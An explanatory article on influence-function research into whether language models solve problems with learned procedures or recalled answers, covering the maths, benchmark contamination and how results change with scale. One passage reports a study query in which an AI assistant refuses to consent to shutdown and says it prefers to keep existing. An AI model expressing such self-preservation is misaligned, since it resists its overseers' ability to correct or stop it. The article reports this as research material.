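# Influence-function evidence on whether language models reason from procedures or from memorised answers

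## What would show whether a model reasons from procedures or from memorised answers?

Influence functions are a statistical tool for estimating how much one item of training data changed the behaviour of a trained model. Since 2023, researchers have applied them to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, partly to find out whether a model solves a problem by applying a method it has learned or by recalling answers, or pieces of answers, from its training data. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Roger Grosse and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published theirs in 2023, and Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* summarises it for general readers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same tool to compare simple mathematics with the recall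 of facts.

### From training text to a worked answer

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it; a "7B" model has about seven billion. During pretraining, developers run text through the model, by now trillions of tokens, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The finished model contains the weights but not the text, so anything it retains from a web page is stored as changes to the weights. Researchers who study the effect of training text divide it into documents, which in both main studies are 512 tokens long, or a few hundred words.

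A model fresh from pretraining (a "base" model) continues whatever text it receives, so it follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning corrects this with a shorter round of further training, typically on sample instructions paired with good responses. Ruis and colleagues generated their answers with fine-tuned Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They traced those answers back only to the pretraining text because they assumed that fine-tuning mostly sharpens abilities a model already has.

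If the prompt asks for step-by-step work, such a model writes intermediate results before the final one. The text it writes is the completion, and the prompt and completion together make up a query. One prompt in the study was to calculate (7 - 4) * 7. The 7B model wrote that 7 - 4 = 3, then that 3 * 7 = 21, and gave 21 as the answer. The model predicts each token from the prompt and what it has already written, so it had the 3 available when it reached the multiplication. The dispute is over whether it produced the 3 and the 21 by following a procedure or by recalling memorised answers.

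### The retrieval view and its rival

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the most prominent case that language models rely on recall. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes them as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using statistics of the text it was built from. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model, on this account, rebuilds a plausible continuation word by word, which Kambhampati calls "universal approximate retrieval". Mixing and matching in this way produces new combinations, which explains the models' appeal, but it also leads to errors because the models can't reliably reproduce a memorised answer.

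Kambhampati's evidence comes from planning problems. GPT-4 got about 30 percent of plans right in Blocks World, a standard test in which a program must find a sequence of moves that restacks some blocks. When Kambhampati's group renamed the actions and objects but kept the logic of the problems the same, GPT-4's accuracy collapsed. Conventional planning software has no trouble with the renamed problems because it doesn't rely on the names.

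*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, applies the retrieval claim to "standard" models that simply generate one token after another. It judges OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to produce long private chains of reasoning, to be fundamentally different. The Command R models in the Ruis study are of the standard sort, so the study examines the retrieval view on the kind of model its proponents applied it to. *Position* (2025), by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, argues that the text a model generates before its answer is not a dependable guide to how it reached the answer. If that is right, the written-out working for (7 - 4) * 7 does not by itself prove that the model followed those steps.

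A stricter version of the view is easier to test. In a plain-language account of their study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues describe a common hypothesis that a model reasons by retrieving the answer to each intermediate step from its weights. For example, it would retrieve 7 - 4 = 3 and 3 * 7 = 21 and combine them. Laura Ruis, the first author, expected to find this when she began the project.

The opposing view is that training leaves the model with reusable methods. From many examples of people working out brackets, it has extracted a common method that it can apply to numbers it never saw together. Ruis and colleagues use the term "procedural knowledge" for information that shows how to reach a solution, such as formulas, code or worked examples. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) takes a similar position on programming. It describes models as compiling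 a task into an internal state that carries recoverable information about the desired function, the programming language and the strategy.

A single model could both reason from procedures and recall memorised answers. Nobody can derive the height of Mount Everest, so a model that gives it correctly must have memorised it. Ruis and colleagues accept that models can also retrieve answers to reasoning questions that appeared often enough in training.

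### Why correct answers do not decide the matter

The traditional way to tell learning from memorising in machine learning is to test a model on examples that its developers kept out of the training data. This has become very hard to do at the scale of pretraining. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways test questions get into training data. Web scrapes pick up the benchmark files themselves, or blog posts and teaching materials that go through the solutions; fine-tuning sets contain questions modelled on the benchmark; and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. Kambhampati compares this to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning when it was first asked but now mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions.

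Some base models can reproduce most of a test from memory. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. In one run on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question about selling duck eggs, then wrote out the next two questions in the test with worked solutions, though neither question was in its input. In total, it reproduced 80.1 percent of GSM8K with the correct final answers and 96.3 percent of the programming test HumanEval with the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 0.8 percent of GSM8K under the same conditions, so leakage varies widely between models. A model can therefore write a plausible chain of reasoning steps entirely from memory.

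A model might have been able to solve leaked questions even if it had memorised their answers. When Qin and colleagues counted every leaked item as wrong, the ERNIE model's GSM8K score dropped from 91.21 to 17.21. The lower score is a floor because it assumes the model would otherwise have failed every memorised question. The model's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores, but we can't tell where from the scores alone.

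A model can also benefit from having seen a problem without reciting its answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that every leading model tested could reproduce the original human fix, or verbatim details of the task description, for at least some problems in a widely used coding benchmark. OpenAI compares the models to students who have seen an exam in advance and will do better even if they have not memorised the answers.

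Two experiments measured how much exposure to test material raises scores by controlling what the models were trained on. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers pretrained dozens of models on text containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, and rose sharply at around 100. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built new multiple-choice programming tasks, each of which depended on an arbitrary fact that could not be worked out by reasoning. Singh trained one version of each model on the facts for half the tasks and another version on the facts for the other half. Accuracy on a task was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher in the version trained on its fact, where random guessing would score 25 percent. Most of that gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, and a gain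 of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when Singh changed their structure but kept their logic.

Singh's result makes renaming tests like Kambhampati's harder to interpret. A model that passes a reworded problem may still be drawing on the original, because leaked knowledge carries over to new wording. Failure shows that the model depended on the familiar wording, but not whether it was reciting a plan or using a method that only familiar wording could trigger.

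### What each view predicts about the training data

Training-data attribution starts from a model's completion and estimates which training examples produced it. Both main studies use influence functions, which give each document an influence score, the estimated change in the completion's log-probability due to that document. A positive score means the document made the completion more likely.

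Ruis and colleagues describe two extremes. If a model recalls its answers, a limited set of documents containing those answers should contribute heavily, and nearly all others should contribute almost nothing. This set should change from question to question, because each question needs its own stored answer. If the model applies a procedure, it should draw on a wide range of documents that relate to the question more abstractly. Each document would contribute a small amount, and that amount would be similar for every question that calls for the same procedure. Anthropic expects that if a model spliced together training passages, its influential documents would express thoughts nearly identical to those in its output. Influence from documents that share only a theme with the output would suggest that the model had formed more general concepts.

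Judging whether a model relies heavily on a small set of documents requires a baseline. Ruis and colleagues used factual recall, where a model can succeed only by retrieving the answer. For each model, they computed influence scores for 40 factual queries, such as one asking for the tallest mountain in the world and its height, and for 40 reasoning queries, then checked whether the two patterns of influence looked alike.

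The question about (7 - 4) * 7 shows which documents the comparison turns on. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of document | Example | Influence if the model recalls answers | Influence if the model applies a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the answer | An answer key with the line (7 - 4) * 7 = 21 | Large for this question, slight for others | No larger than for other worked examples |
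| Holds a step answer | A story in which someone has 7 apples, gives away 4 and keeps 3 | Large for questions that need this step | Slight |
| Shows the method with other numbers | A lesson that solves (9 - 2) * 5 by doing the brackets first | Slight | Modest, and similar for all questions of this type |
| Only looks similar | A match report with the score 7-4 | Slight | Slight |

A step answer is the result of one intermediate calculation, here 7 - 4 = 3 or 3 * 7 = 21. Ruis and colleagues counted calculations written in words or contained in a longer sum, but not the same numbers moved across the equals sign, so 3 + 4 = 7 would not count as an answer to 7 - 4. If one document held the first step and another held the second, they had to count the pair as a full answer, because a model that combines stored results can take them from different documents.

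Real documents are harder to classify than the table suggests. For the question (5 + 4) * 2, Ruis and colleagues found the step 4 + 5 = 9 among long lists of sums in a post about a number puzzle. That text supplies the step but teaches nothing about brackets. For (5 - 3) * 12, they found the step in a page of solutions to order-of-operations exercises, which works through an expression containing (5 - 3) and also demonstrates that brackets come first. The page's influence on that question alone can't establish which of these two features mattered, but its influence on other questions can. It was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and Ruis and colleagues concluded that it mattered mainly for reasons other than containing the answer to the step.

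Documents that only look similar are included to catch a different mistake, because questions of one type share a layout as well as a procedure. A document could influence all of them alike merely because it is laid out the same way. Anthropic reports a case of shallow resemblance in its smallest model, where a passage influential for a mathematical word problem shared only the word "clip" with it. Ruis and colleagues controlled for superficial resemblance with queries that look like the real ones but require no reasoning. One states that the slope of a line is -22 and then asks for the slope.

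The two predictions fit Kambhampati's version of the retrieval view less neatly than the stricter one. A system that rebuilds text word by word from everything it has seen could also draw a little on each of many documents, and Kambhampati already counts a skill that fine-tuning compiles from examples as a form of memory. Thin, widespread influence is therefore better evidence against stored answers than against approximate retrieval in general. Telling approximate retrieval from a learned procedure also requires looking at what the influential documents contain. If the model recombines familiar wording, they should tend to share words and layout with the question, whether or not they show how to solve anything, whereas if it has learned a procedure, they should tend to show the method, even in code or another notation.

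## How does an influence function score a training document?

An influence score estimates how adding one more copy of a document to the training data would change the probability of a model's completion. Measuring this directly would mean adding a copy of, say, a lesson that solves (9 - 2) * 5 by doing the brackets first, training the model again, and checking whether its completion for (7 - 4) * 7 had become more likely. Doing this for millions of documents is impractical because it would require training millions of models.

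*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to estimate a training example's effect on a model's predictions without retraining the model, using a technique that statisticians had developed decades earlier. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version efficient enough for language models with up to 52 billion weights, and Ruis and colleagues adopted it.

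### From an extra copy to a formula

The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights in a single list. L(d, θ) is the loss on document d, which is the negative sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the document's tokens, so a low loss means the model predicts the document well. J(θ) is the average loss over all N training documents, and θ* is the set of weights that minimises this average.

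Now give document d a little extra weight, ε, in the training objective:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(d, θ)

Statisticians call this the response function because it describes how the best weights respond as ε changes. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding one copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N to removing one.

Computing the response function exactly would take retraining, but computing its slope at ε = 0 does not. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and at a minimum every slope is zero:

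∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(d, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(d, θ*) = 0. Rearranged, that is

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, with one row and one column for every weight. A first-order expansion treats the response function as a straight line near ε = 0, so one extra copy of the document shifts the weights by approximately the line's slope times 1/N.

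What remains is to get from the weights to the output. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule, the effect of the document on f is

score(d) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ*)

It is easiest to read this from right to left. The document gradient ∇L(d, θ*), taken with the minus sign, is the direction in which to push the weights so that the model predicts the document better. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns that push into the distance the weights would move before the rest of the training data stopped them. The query gradient ∇f(θ*) then shows how much this movement changes the log-probability of the completion. (The small ᵀ means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.)

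Because f is a log-probability, helpful documents get positive scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention, so deleting a document with a positive score should lower the model's confidence. Koh and Liang instead measure the effect on the loss, so helpful documents get negative scores. Ruis and colleagues also describe f as a loss, which would flip the sign if taken literally, but they interpret positive scores as gains in log-probability, as Grosse and colleagues do.

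### What the Hessian adds

A simpler method would leave out the Hessian and multiply the two gradients directly. An invented model with two weights shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1), so increasing either weight helps the completion equally. Document A pushes only on the first weight, with strength 2, and document B pushes only on the second, with strength 1. (Each push is in the direction that makes the document itself more likely, which accounts for the minus sign.) The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 10 and 1.

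| Document | Push on the weights | Plain dot product with the query gradient | Movement after dividing by the curvature | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The dot product ranks A first, but the influence score ranks B first by a factor of five, because the training loss curves ten times more steeply along the first weight than along the second. Many other documents depend on the first weight having its present value, so A's push moves it only a little before their losses start to rise. Few documents depend on the second weight, so B's push moves it a long way despite being half as strong. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training points.

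They also give an example with real data, using a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. Similarly, when Grosse and colleagues ranked training text for a language model with 810 million weights by plain dot product, without the Hessian, the top passages had no noticeable relationship to the query. *Steering by Influence* (2026) interprets the Hessian correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

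### Networks that never reach a minimum

The derivation assumed that θ* is a minimum of the training loss and the only one, but neither assumption holds for a large neural network. Such a network has many roughly equivalent sets of weights, so the training loss is flat in some directions. Developers also stop training well before the loss reaches its lowest point, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting, so the loss may even curve downwards at the final weights.

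In the two-weight example, if the loss were flat in the second direction, the Hessian entry would be 0 instead of 1, and computing B's score would require dividing by zero. If the entry were −1, B's score would change from 1 to −1, making a helpful document look harmful.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked what influence functions actually estimate under these conditions, since they often match retraining poorly. They split the gap between the two into five parts, and three of these did most of the damage:

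- A network retrained from scratch may settle in a different minimum from the original one, whereas the formula only looks at the neighbourhood of the original weights.
- The practical fix for flat directions, a damping term explained below, holds the weights close to where they started.
- If training stopped early, retraining without a document also changes the model simply by training it for longer, which has nothing to do with the document.

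The remaining two parts, the straight-line approximation and the imperfect handling of the inverse Hessian, were much smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question, and they wrote that question down as the proximal Bregman response function. With θˢ for the weights at which training actually stopped, it is

θˢ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(d, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

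The middle term is the same as before, the extra weight on document d. The last term penalises any movement away from the trained weights, and λ sets how severely. The first term replaces the training loss. It penalises changes in the model's predictions on each training document, measured by the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new outputs minus the value one would get by extending a straight line from the old outputs:

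D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ (y − yˢ)

Here y is the network's new outputs and yˢ is its old ones. Because the usual training loss is bowl-shaped in the outputs, D is never negative and is zero when the outputs are unchanged. Bae and colleagues explain that, for such losses, the term is equivalent to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the real next tokens.

This gets around the missing minimum. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out, both penalties are zero at θˢ and can't go below zero. So when ε is 0, the trained weights are the minimum by construction, however early training stopped, and the derivation goes through as before. The result is

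score(d) = −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(d, θˢ)

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the average over the training data of JᵀH_yJ, where J describes how the network's outputs change with its weights and H_y describes how the loss curves as the outputs change. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) splits the ordinary Hessian into G plus a remainder that contains the network's own curvature. Using G drops that remainder, which means treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights. The benefit is that G never has negative curvature.

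The curvature matrix can still have flat directions, which is why the formula includes λ. I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding λI raises the curvature in every direction by λ. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature. In the two-weight example with entries 10 and 0, this gives λ = 0.5, and B's score becomes 1/0.5 = 2 instead of infinity. The researchers' choice of λ therefore limits how much a flat direction can contribute to the score.

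Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the new target, the proximal Bregman response, on five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, while those with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

Both main studies therefore answer a more local question than the one at the start of this section. They estimate what would happen to the completion if the finished model were adjusted to predict document d slightly better, while its other predictions and its weights stayed near their present values. Grosse and colleagues expect this to miss some effects of a long training run, such as the formation of complex circuits or a wholesale rearrangement of the model's representations. This is a concern here because a general method for arithmetic might form in that way. A lesson on brackets that helped the model form the method early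 in training could get a small score if one more such lesson would barely change the finished model.

### EK-FAC, step by step

For a model with 7 billion weights, G has 7 billion rows and columns, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. The standard workaround was an iterative method called LiSSA, which avoids storing the matrix. But LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every query.

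Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which they fit once for each model and could then reuse for any number of queries. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the basic approximation, K-FAC, to speed up neural network training. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) added the eigenvalue correction.

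A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Both studies compute influence only through the feed-forward weights and treat the attention weights as fixed. The feed-forward weights make up most of the model, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. This simplification may be safe for facts, but it is less clearly safe for reasoning, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that some forms of reasoning seem to take place in the attention layers.

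**The approximation treats the layers as independent.** It ignores every entry of G that links weights in different layers, which leaves one block per layer that can be inverted separately. A document's score is then a sum of contributions from each layer. These can be divided further among the document's tokens, so researchers can see which phrase contributes most to the score.

**Factor each block.** Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so its block of G has a million rows and a million columns, or 10¹² entries. For a single token, though, the gradient for each weight is simply a product of two numbers: the activity of the input it reads from, and the gradient arriving at the output it feeds. K-FAC assumes that these two quantities are statistically independent, which lets it replace the average of a product with the product of two averages:

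G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S

A contains the average products of pairs of inputs, and S contains the average products of pairs of output gradients. Each has only a million entries. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the computer inverts two matrices with 1,000 rows each instead of one with a million rows.

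Researchers estimate A and S by running a sample of training text through the model. For S, they draw the next token from the model's own predictions instead of using the one in the text. The average then equals G, whereas using the real tokens gives a different matrix with worse properties.

EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues. Any matrix like G can be described by a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the curvature along each, its eigenvalues. K-FAC gets its directions by combining those of A and S, and its curvatures by multiplying theirs. In the example, each of the million curvatures is the product of one of 1,000 numbers from A and one of 1,000 from S, but the true curvatures need not have that form. EK-FAC keeps the directions and measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient in that direction. George and colleagues proved that these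 curvatures give the smallest total squared error in G for those directions. They also caution that a closer match to G doesn't guarantee a closer match once the inverse is applied to a gradient.

The correction also helps with language models, where the gradient for a document is a sum over all its tokens. The curvature along a direction would grow in proportion to the document's length if the tokens' contributions were unrelated, and with the square of the length if they were identical. For a document of 512 tokens, the two assumptions differ by a factor of 512, and the actual growth probably varies from one direction to another. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measured the curvatures on the full gradient sums.

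How much this matters in practice is not settled. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC approximated the proximal Bregman response about as well as LiSSA did, both in small networks and in their 810-million-weight language model, and that both methods beat the plain dot product. But in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to test such methods. They saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction and used K-FAC without it.

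Ruis and colleagues fitted EK-FAC on 100,000 documents spread evenly through pretraining. Even in factored form, it took about 70 billion numbers for the 7B model and 320 billion for the 35B, roughly ten times the size of each model. To find the directions, they had to split A and S into blocks, two for the 7B model and four for the 35B, and ignore the entries outside them.

They computed the query gradients on the fine-tuned version of each model, which produced the answers, but computed the document gradients and the curvature on the base version. This assumes that a small change in the base model's weights would pass through fine-tuning unaltered, a simplification they take from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). Many of Grosse and colleagues' completions came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four pretrained models they analysed.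 For those completions, their scores show which documents make the answer more likely in a smaller, related model, rather than in the one that produced it.

### Searching the training data

Once EK-FAC is in place, computing the document gradients is the main expense. Computing one for every document in the pretraining data would cost about as much as pretraining, which already meant millions of dollars for large models in 2023, and a naive search would repeat the computation for every query.

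Grosse and colleagues first tried filtering documents by TF-IDF, a standard search-engine measure that counts the words two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. They then computed influence scores for only the top 10,000 documents. This saves computation, but it partly determines which kinds of document can be found influential. For (7 - 4) * 7, the filter would pass documents containing the same digits and symbols, but it might never pass a lesson that explains brackets in words or a program that evaluates expressions. A study of reasoning that relied on this filter could find that models depend on near copies of the question only because the filter had removed other relevant documents.

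Their alternative, query batching, works because a document's gradient is the same whatever the query. The computer calculates it once, compares it with many queries, and discards it. But all the query gradients must be in memory together, and each is as large as the feed-forward part of the model, so Grosse and colleagues compressed them. In the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a query gradient is a table of a million numbers. Approximating it by a sum of 32 tables, each built from one column and one row, takes 64,000 numbers. They found that this added negligible error to the scores and allowed them to hold hundreds of queries in memory at once.

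Even with query batching, neither study could score the whole training set, so both used a sample. Grosse and colleagues estimated that for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered documents would contain as many highly influential ones as the filter had found, and they scanned at least 10 million to be safe. Ruis and colleagues followed the order in which the models had seen the pretraining data and drew six documents at random from each batch, for a total of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. That would be 0.25% of a trillion-token pretraining set. They scored every document in the sample for 100 queries per model, 20 of which were controls.

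To measure how much the shortcuts change the scores, they compared scores with and without them on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2. Compressing the query gradients gave scores that had a correlation of 0.96 with the uncompressed ones. Also splitting the curvature matrices lowered the correlation to 0.95 with two blocks and 0.93 with four. These correlations are reassuring, but they come from a model more than fifty times smaller than the 7B model, because the full calculation is infeasible for the larger models.

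### Units and normalisation

Grosse and colleagues interpret a score of 1 to mean that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), multiplying its probability by about 2.72. A score of 0.1 would multiply it by about 1.11, and a score of −1 would divide it by about 2.72.

The absolute size of a score needs some caution. In the derivation, the score is a rate of change per unit of ε, and one copy of a document corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the effect of one copy is the score divided by N. Grosse and colleagues' formula for their scores omits this division, although their interpretation requires it. Because N is the same for every document, the division doesn't change how a model's documents rank or the ratio between two scores.

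Scores are also hard to compare across queries, because completions differ in how much log-probability there is to explain. Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each score by the completion's information content, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave it. If a document raises the log-probability of two completions by 0.1 each, and their information contents are 2 and 20 nats, its scores per nat are 0.05 and 0.005. Without this step, a comparison between a one-line fact and a worked solution would partly reflect the completions' length and predictability. Dividing all of a query's scores by the same number doesn't change the ranking of documents for that query or the correlation between two queries' scores, so the step matters only for claims about how large the influence is.

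Dividing by the length of the document's gradient, by contrast, does change the ranking. Documents that the model predicts badly tend to have large gradients, and these can score highly for almost any query. Suppose the two-weight example also has a document C, such as a page of garbled text, with a push of (30, 0). Its score is 30/10 = 3, which is higher than B's. But its gradient has length 30, so division lowers its score to 0.1, the same as A's, while B's stays at 1. Ruis and colleagues applied this correction when they read the top-ranked documents to look for answers, because earlier work had found that it removes noise. Sindlinger and colleagues also rescale the query's side of the formula, so that only the directions of the two gradients count.

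Once divided by the size of the document's gradient, the score no longer estimates a change in log-probability. A document can have a large gradient because it is garbled or because it contained something the model had yet to learn, and the division lowers the score in both cases. Grosse and colleagues dealt with noise differently, by setting aside documents whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens. These documents often looked irrelevant to the query, but the researchers left open whether their influence was genuine or an error of the method.

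## What changes in the influential documents as models grow?

Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for four pretrained language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. For the smallest model, the most influential documents often shared little with the query except a few words. For the largest, they tended to share the query's subject or its way of solving a problem. Most of the evidence for this consists of examples, so it depends on which queries the researchers chose and which documents they displayed.

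### The queries and the check on the scores

Of the 29 queries listed, seven complete a simple fact, such as what water is composed of, and six continue a famous passage, such as the Gettysburg Address. Five involve mathematics, programming or physics. In another six, an AI assistant talks about its own goals or plays a dangerous machine. Two are translations between English and Mandarin, and three fit none of these groups.

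Most of the documents discussed below come from the unfiltered scan of at least 10 million. Grosse and colleagues checked the scores against the proximal Bregman response for only one language model, the smallest, which has 810 million weights, and they used five queries. On the same model, they also searched 100,000 documents for ones that influenced the completion "the Consumer Price Index" after a prompt about measuring inflation. Of the 50 documents that EK-FAC ranked highest, 36 contained key words from the query, compared with 10 of the top 50 under the plain dot product. The scores therefore pick out related text in the smallest model. They ran no such checks on the three larger models, although the claim about scale depends on comparing those models with the smallest.

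### From shared words to shared methods

One query uses a question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the completion calculates that 48 + 24 = 72. The influential document shown for the 810-million-weight model comes from a lawsuit about a falling elevator car, in which the parties argue over whether some clips were safety devices. The one shown for the 52-billion-weight model explains why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do, adding up the friend counts of four girls and dividing to get the averages. The document ranked just above it is a transcript of someone solving a trigonometry problem. Neither of the larger model's documents halves a number and adds the result to the original, so they resemble the query in their general use of step-by-step calculation.

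The programming example comes closer to showing a shared procedure. Grosse and colleagues gave the models a Python version of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain it. The variables were named A, B, C and D so that the names gave no clue to what the program did. The document displayed for the smallest model merely repeats the letters A, B and C. One of the top documents for the largest model is a binary search in Java, with ordinary names such as "left" and "right". If models reason from procedures, we would expect documents like this one, which shows the same method in a different notation.

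Other examples follow the same pattern. In one, a user persuades the assistant to write a comic account of the singer Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The top 50 documents for the smallest model all contain key words from the text, such as "Nickelback", but have no deeper connection to it. The top 50 for the largest model are political satire, fake news articles and parodies. In another example, the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. The smallest model's documents include a history of Anglican bishops in colonial America, which contains the phrase "continue existing" or a similar one. The largest model's top two are a science-fiction scene in which a crew member suspects that the ship's computer is lonely, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

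The researchers also tested whether influence carries over between languages, a test that doesn't require anyone to judge what a document is about. For both the shutdown query and the water query, they took the ten English documents with the highest scores, translated the query into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same documents again. In the 810-million-weight model, the English documents had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence rose with model size. At 52 billion weights, it was as strong across languages as within English, according to a talk by the study's first author, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse, 2023).

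Each model had its own set of ten documents, which complicates the comparison for the shutdown query. The smallest model's documents scored highly because they shared English phrases with the query, and these phrases disappear in translation. This matters less for the water query, where even a small model's top documents probably state the fact. The smallest model may also have learned too little Korean and Turkish for its documents' influence to carry over. The translation test is still the study's best evidence for growing abstraction, though it covers only two queries.

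Simple facts are the exception to the trend. Grosse and colleagues report that, for queries like the one about inflation, the 100 most influential documents often contain the information needed to complete the sentence, regardless of model size. This is what one would expect of answers that a model can only recall.

### How concentrated is the influence?

Grosse and colleagues examined whether a handful of documents accounted for most of the influence, as recitation would predict. They took the 500 highest scores from a scan of 5 million documents for each of eight queries on the 52-billion-weight model. For most queries, a power law fitted these scores best. In a power law, the number of documents above a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold doubles, so very high scores are rare, but less rare than under a bell curve. A statistical test rejected the power law for two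 of the eight queries.

On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of documents accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. That is a high concentration, but 1 percent of 10 million documents is still 100,000. The researchers describe the measure as crude because it ignores negative scores. If many documents push the completion's probability up or down more or less at random, their effects largely cancel out, but the measure counts only the upward pushes. This makes the total too large and the top documents' share too small.

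The argument against recitation also relies on the size of individual scores. On the 52-billion-weight model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no document scored above 1 for any of the eight queries. The completions contain much more than 1 nat of information. If a completion contained 30 nats, a document with a score of 0.1 would supply one three-hundredth of it. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these completions from many documents together. Unlike the percentages, this conclusion depends on the absolute scale of the scores, which is less certain than their ranking.

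The researchers also used the six famous passages to check that the method could detect recitation. For every model they investigated, the top documents always contained the exact passage. But when they examined many of the assistant's ordinary answers, they found no clear case in which it had copied a whole sentence or followed the ideas of a whole paragraph. For these answers, they searched the documents selected for shared words, where copies would be easiest to find.

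A low score also can't rule out recitation. For the Gettysburg Address, the top document on the largest model scored 0.452. For the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top document was a book review that quotes the sentence in full, yet it scored only 0.009. That is about a ninth of the score of the friendship text for the clips question, although the model almost certainly memorised Tolstoy's line. One likely reason is that the sentence appears so often in the training data that another copy hardly changes its probability. The memorisation is instead evident from the top documents, which all repeat the passage. The evidence against recitation is therefore stronger where the researchers looked for near copies and found none than where they rely on low scores.

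Copies may also lie in the part of the training data that the researchers did not search. Grosse said in his talk that searching the entire training set was a goal, because it would help show whether a model that solves a programming problem has memorised a similar example.

### Reversed word order and role-play

Other results from the same study suggest that even the largest model generalises less than the examples above imply. The documents that influenced the completion "George Washington" after a prompt about the first US president consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this order mattered or was just more common, Grosse and colleagues wrote documents about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They computed how much each document would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

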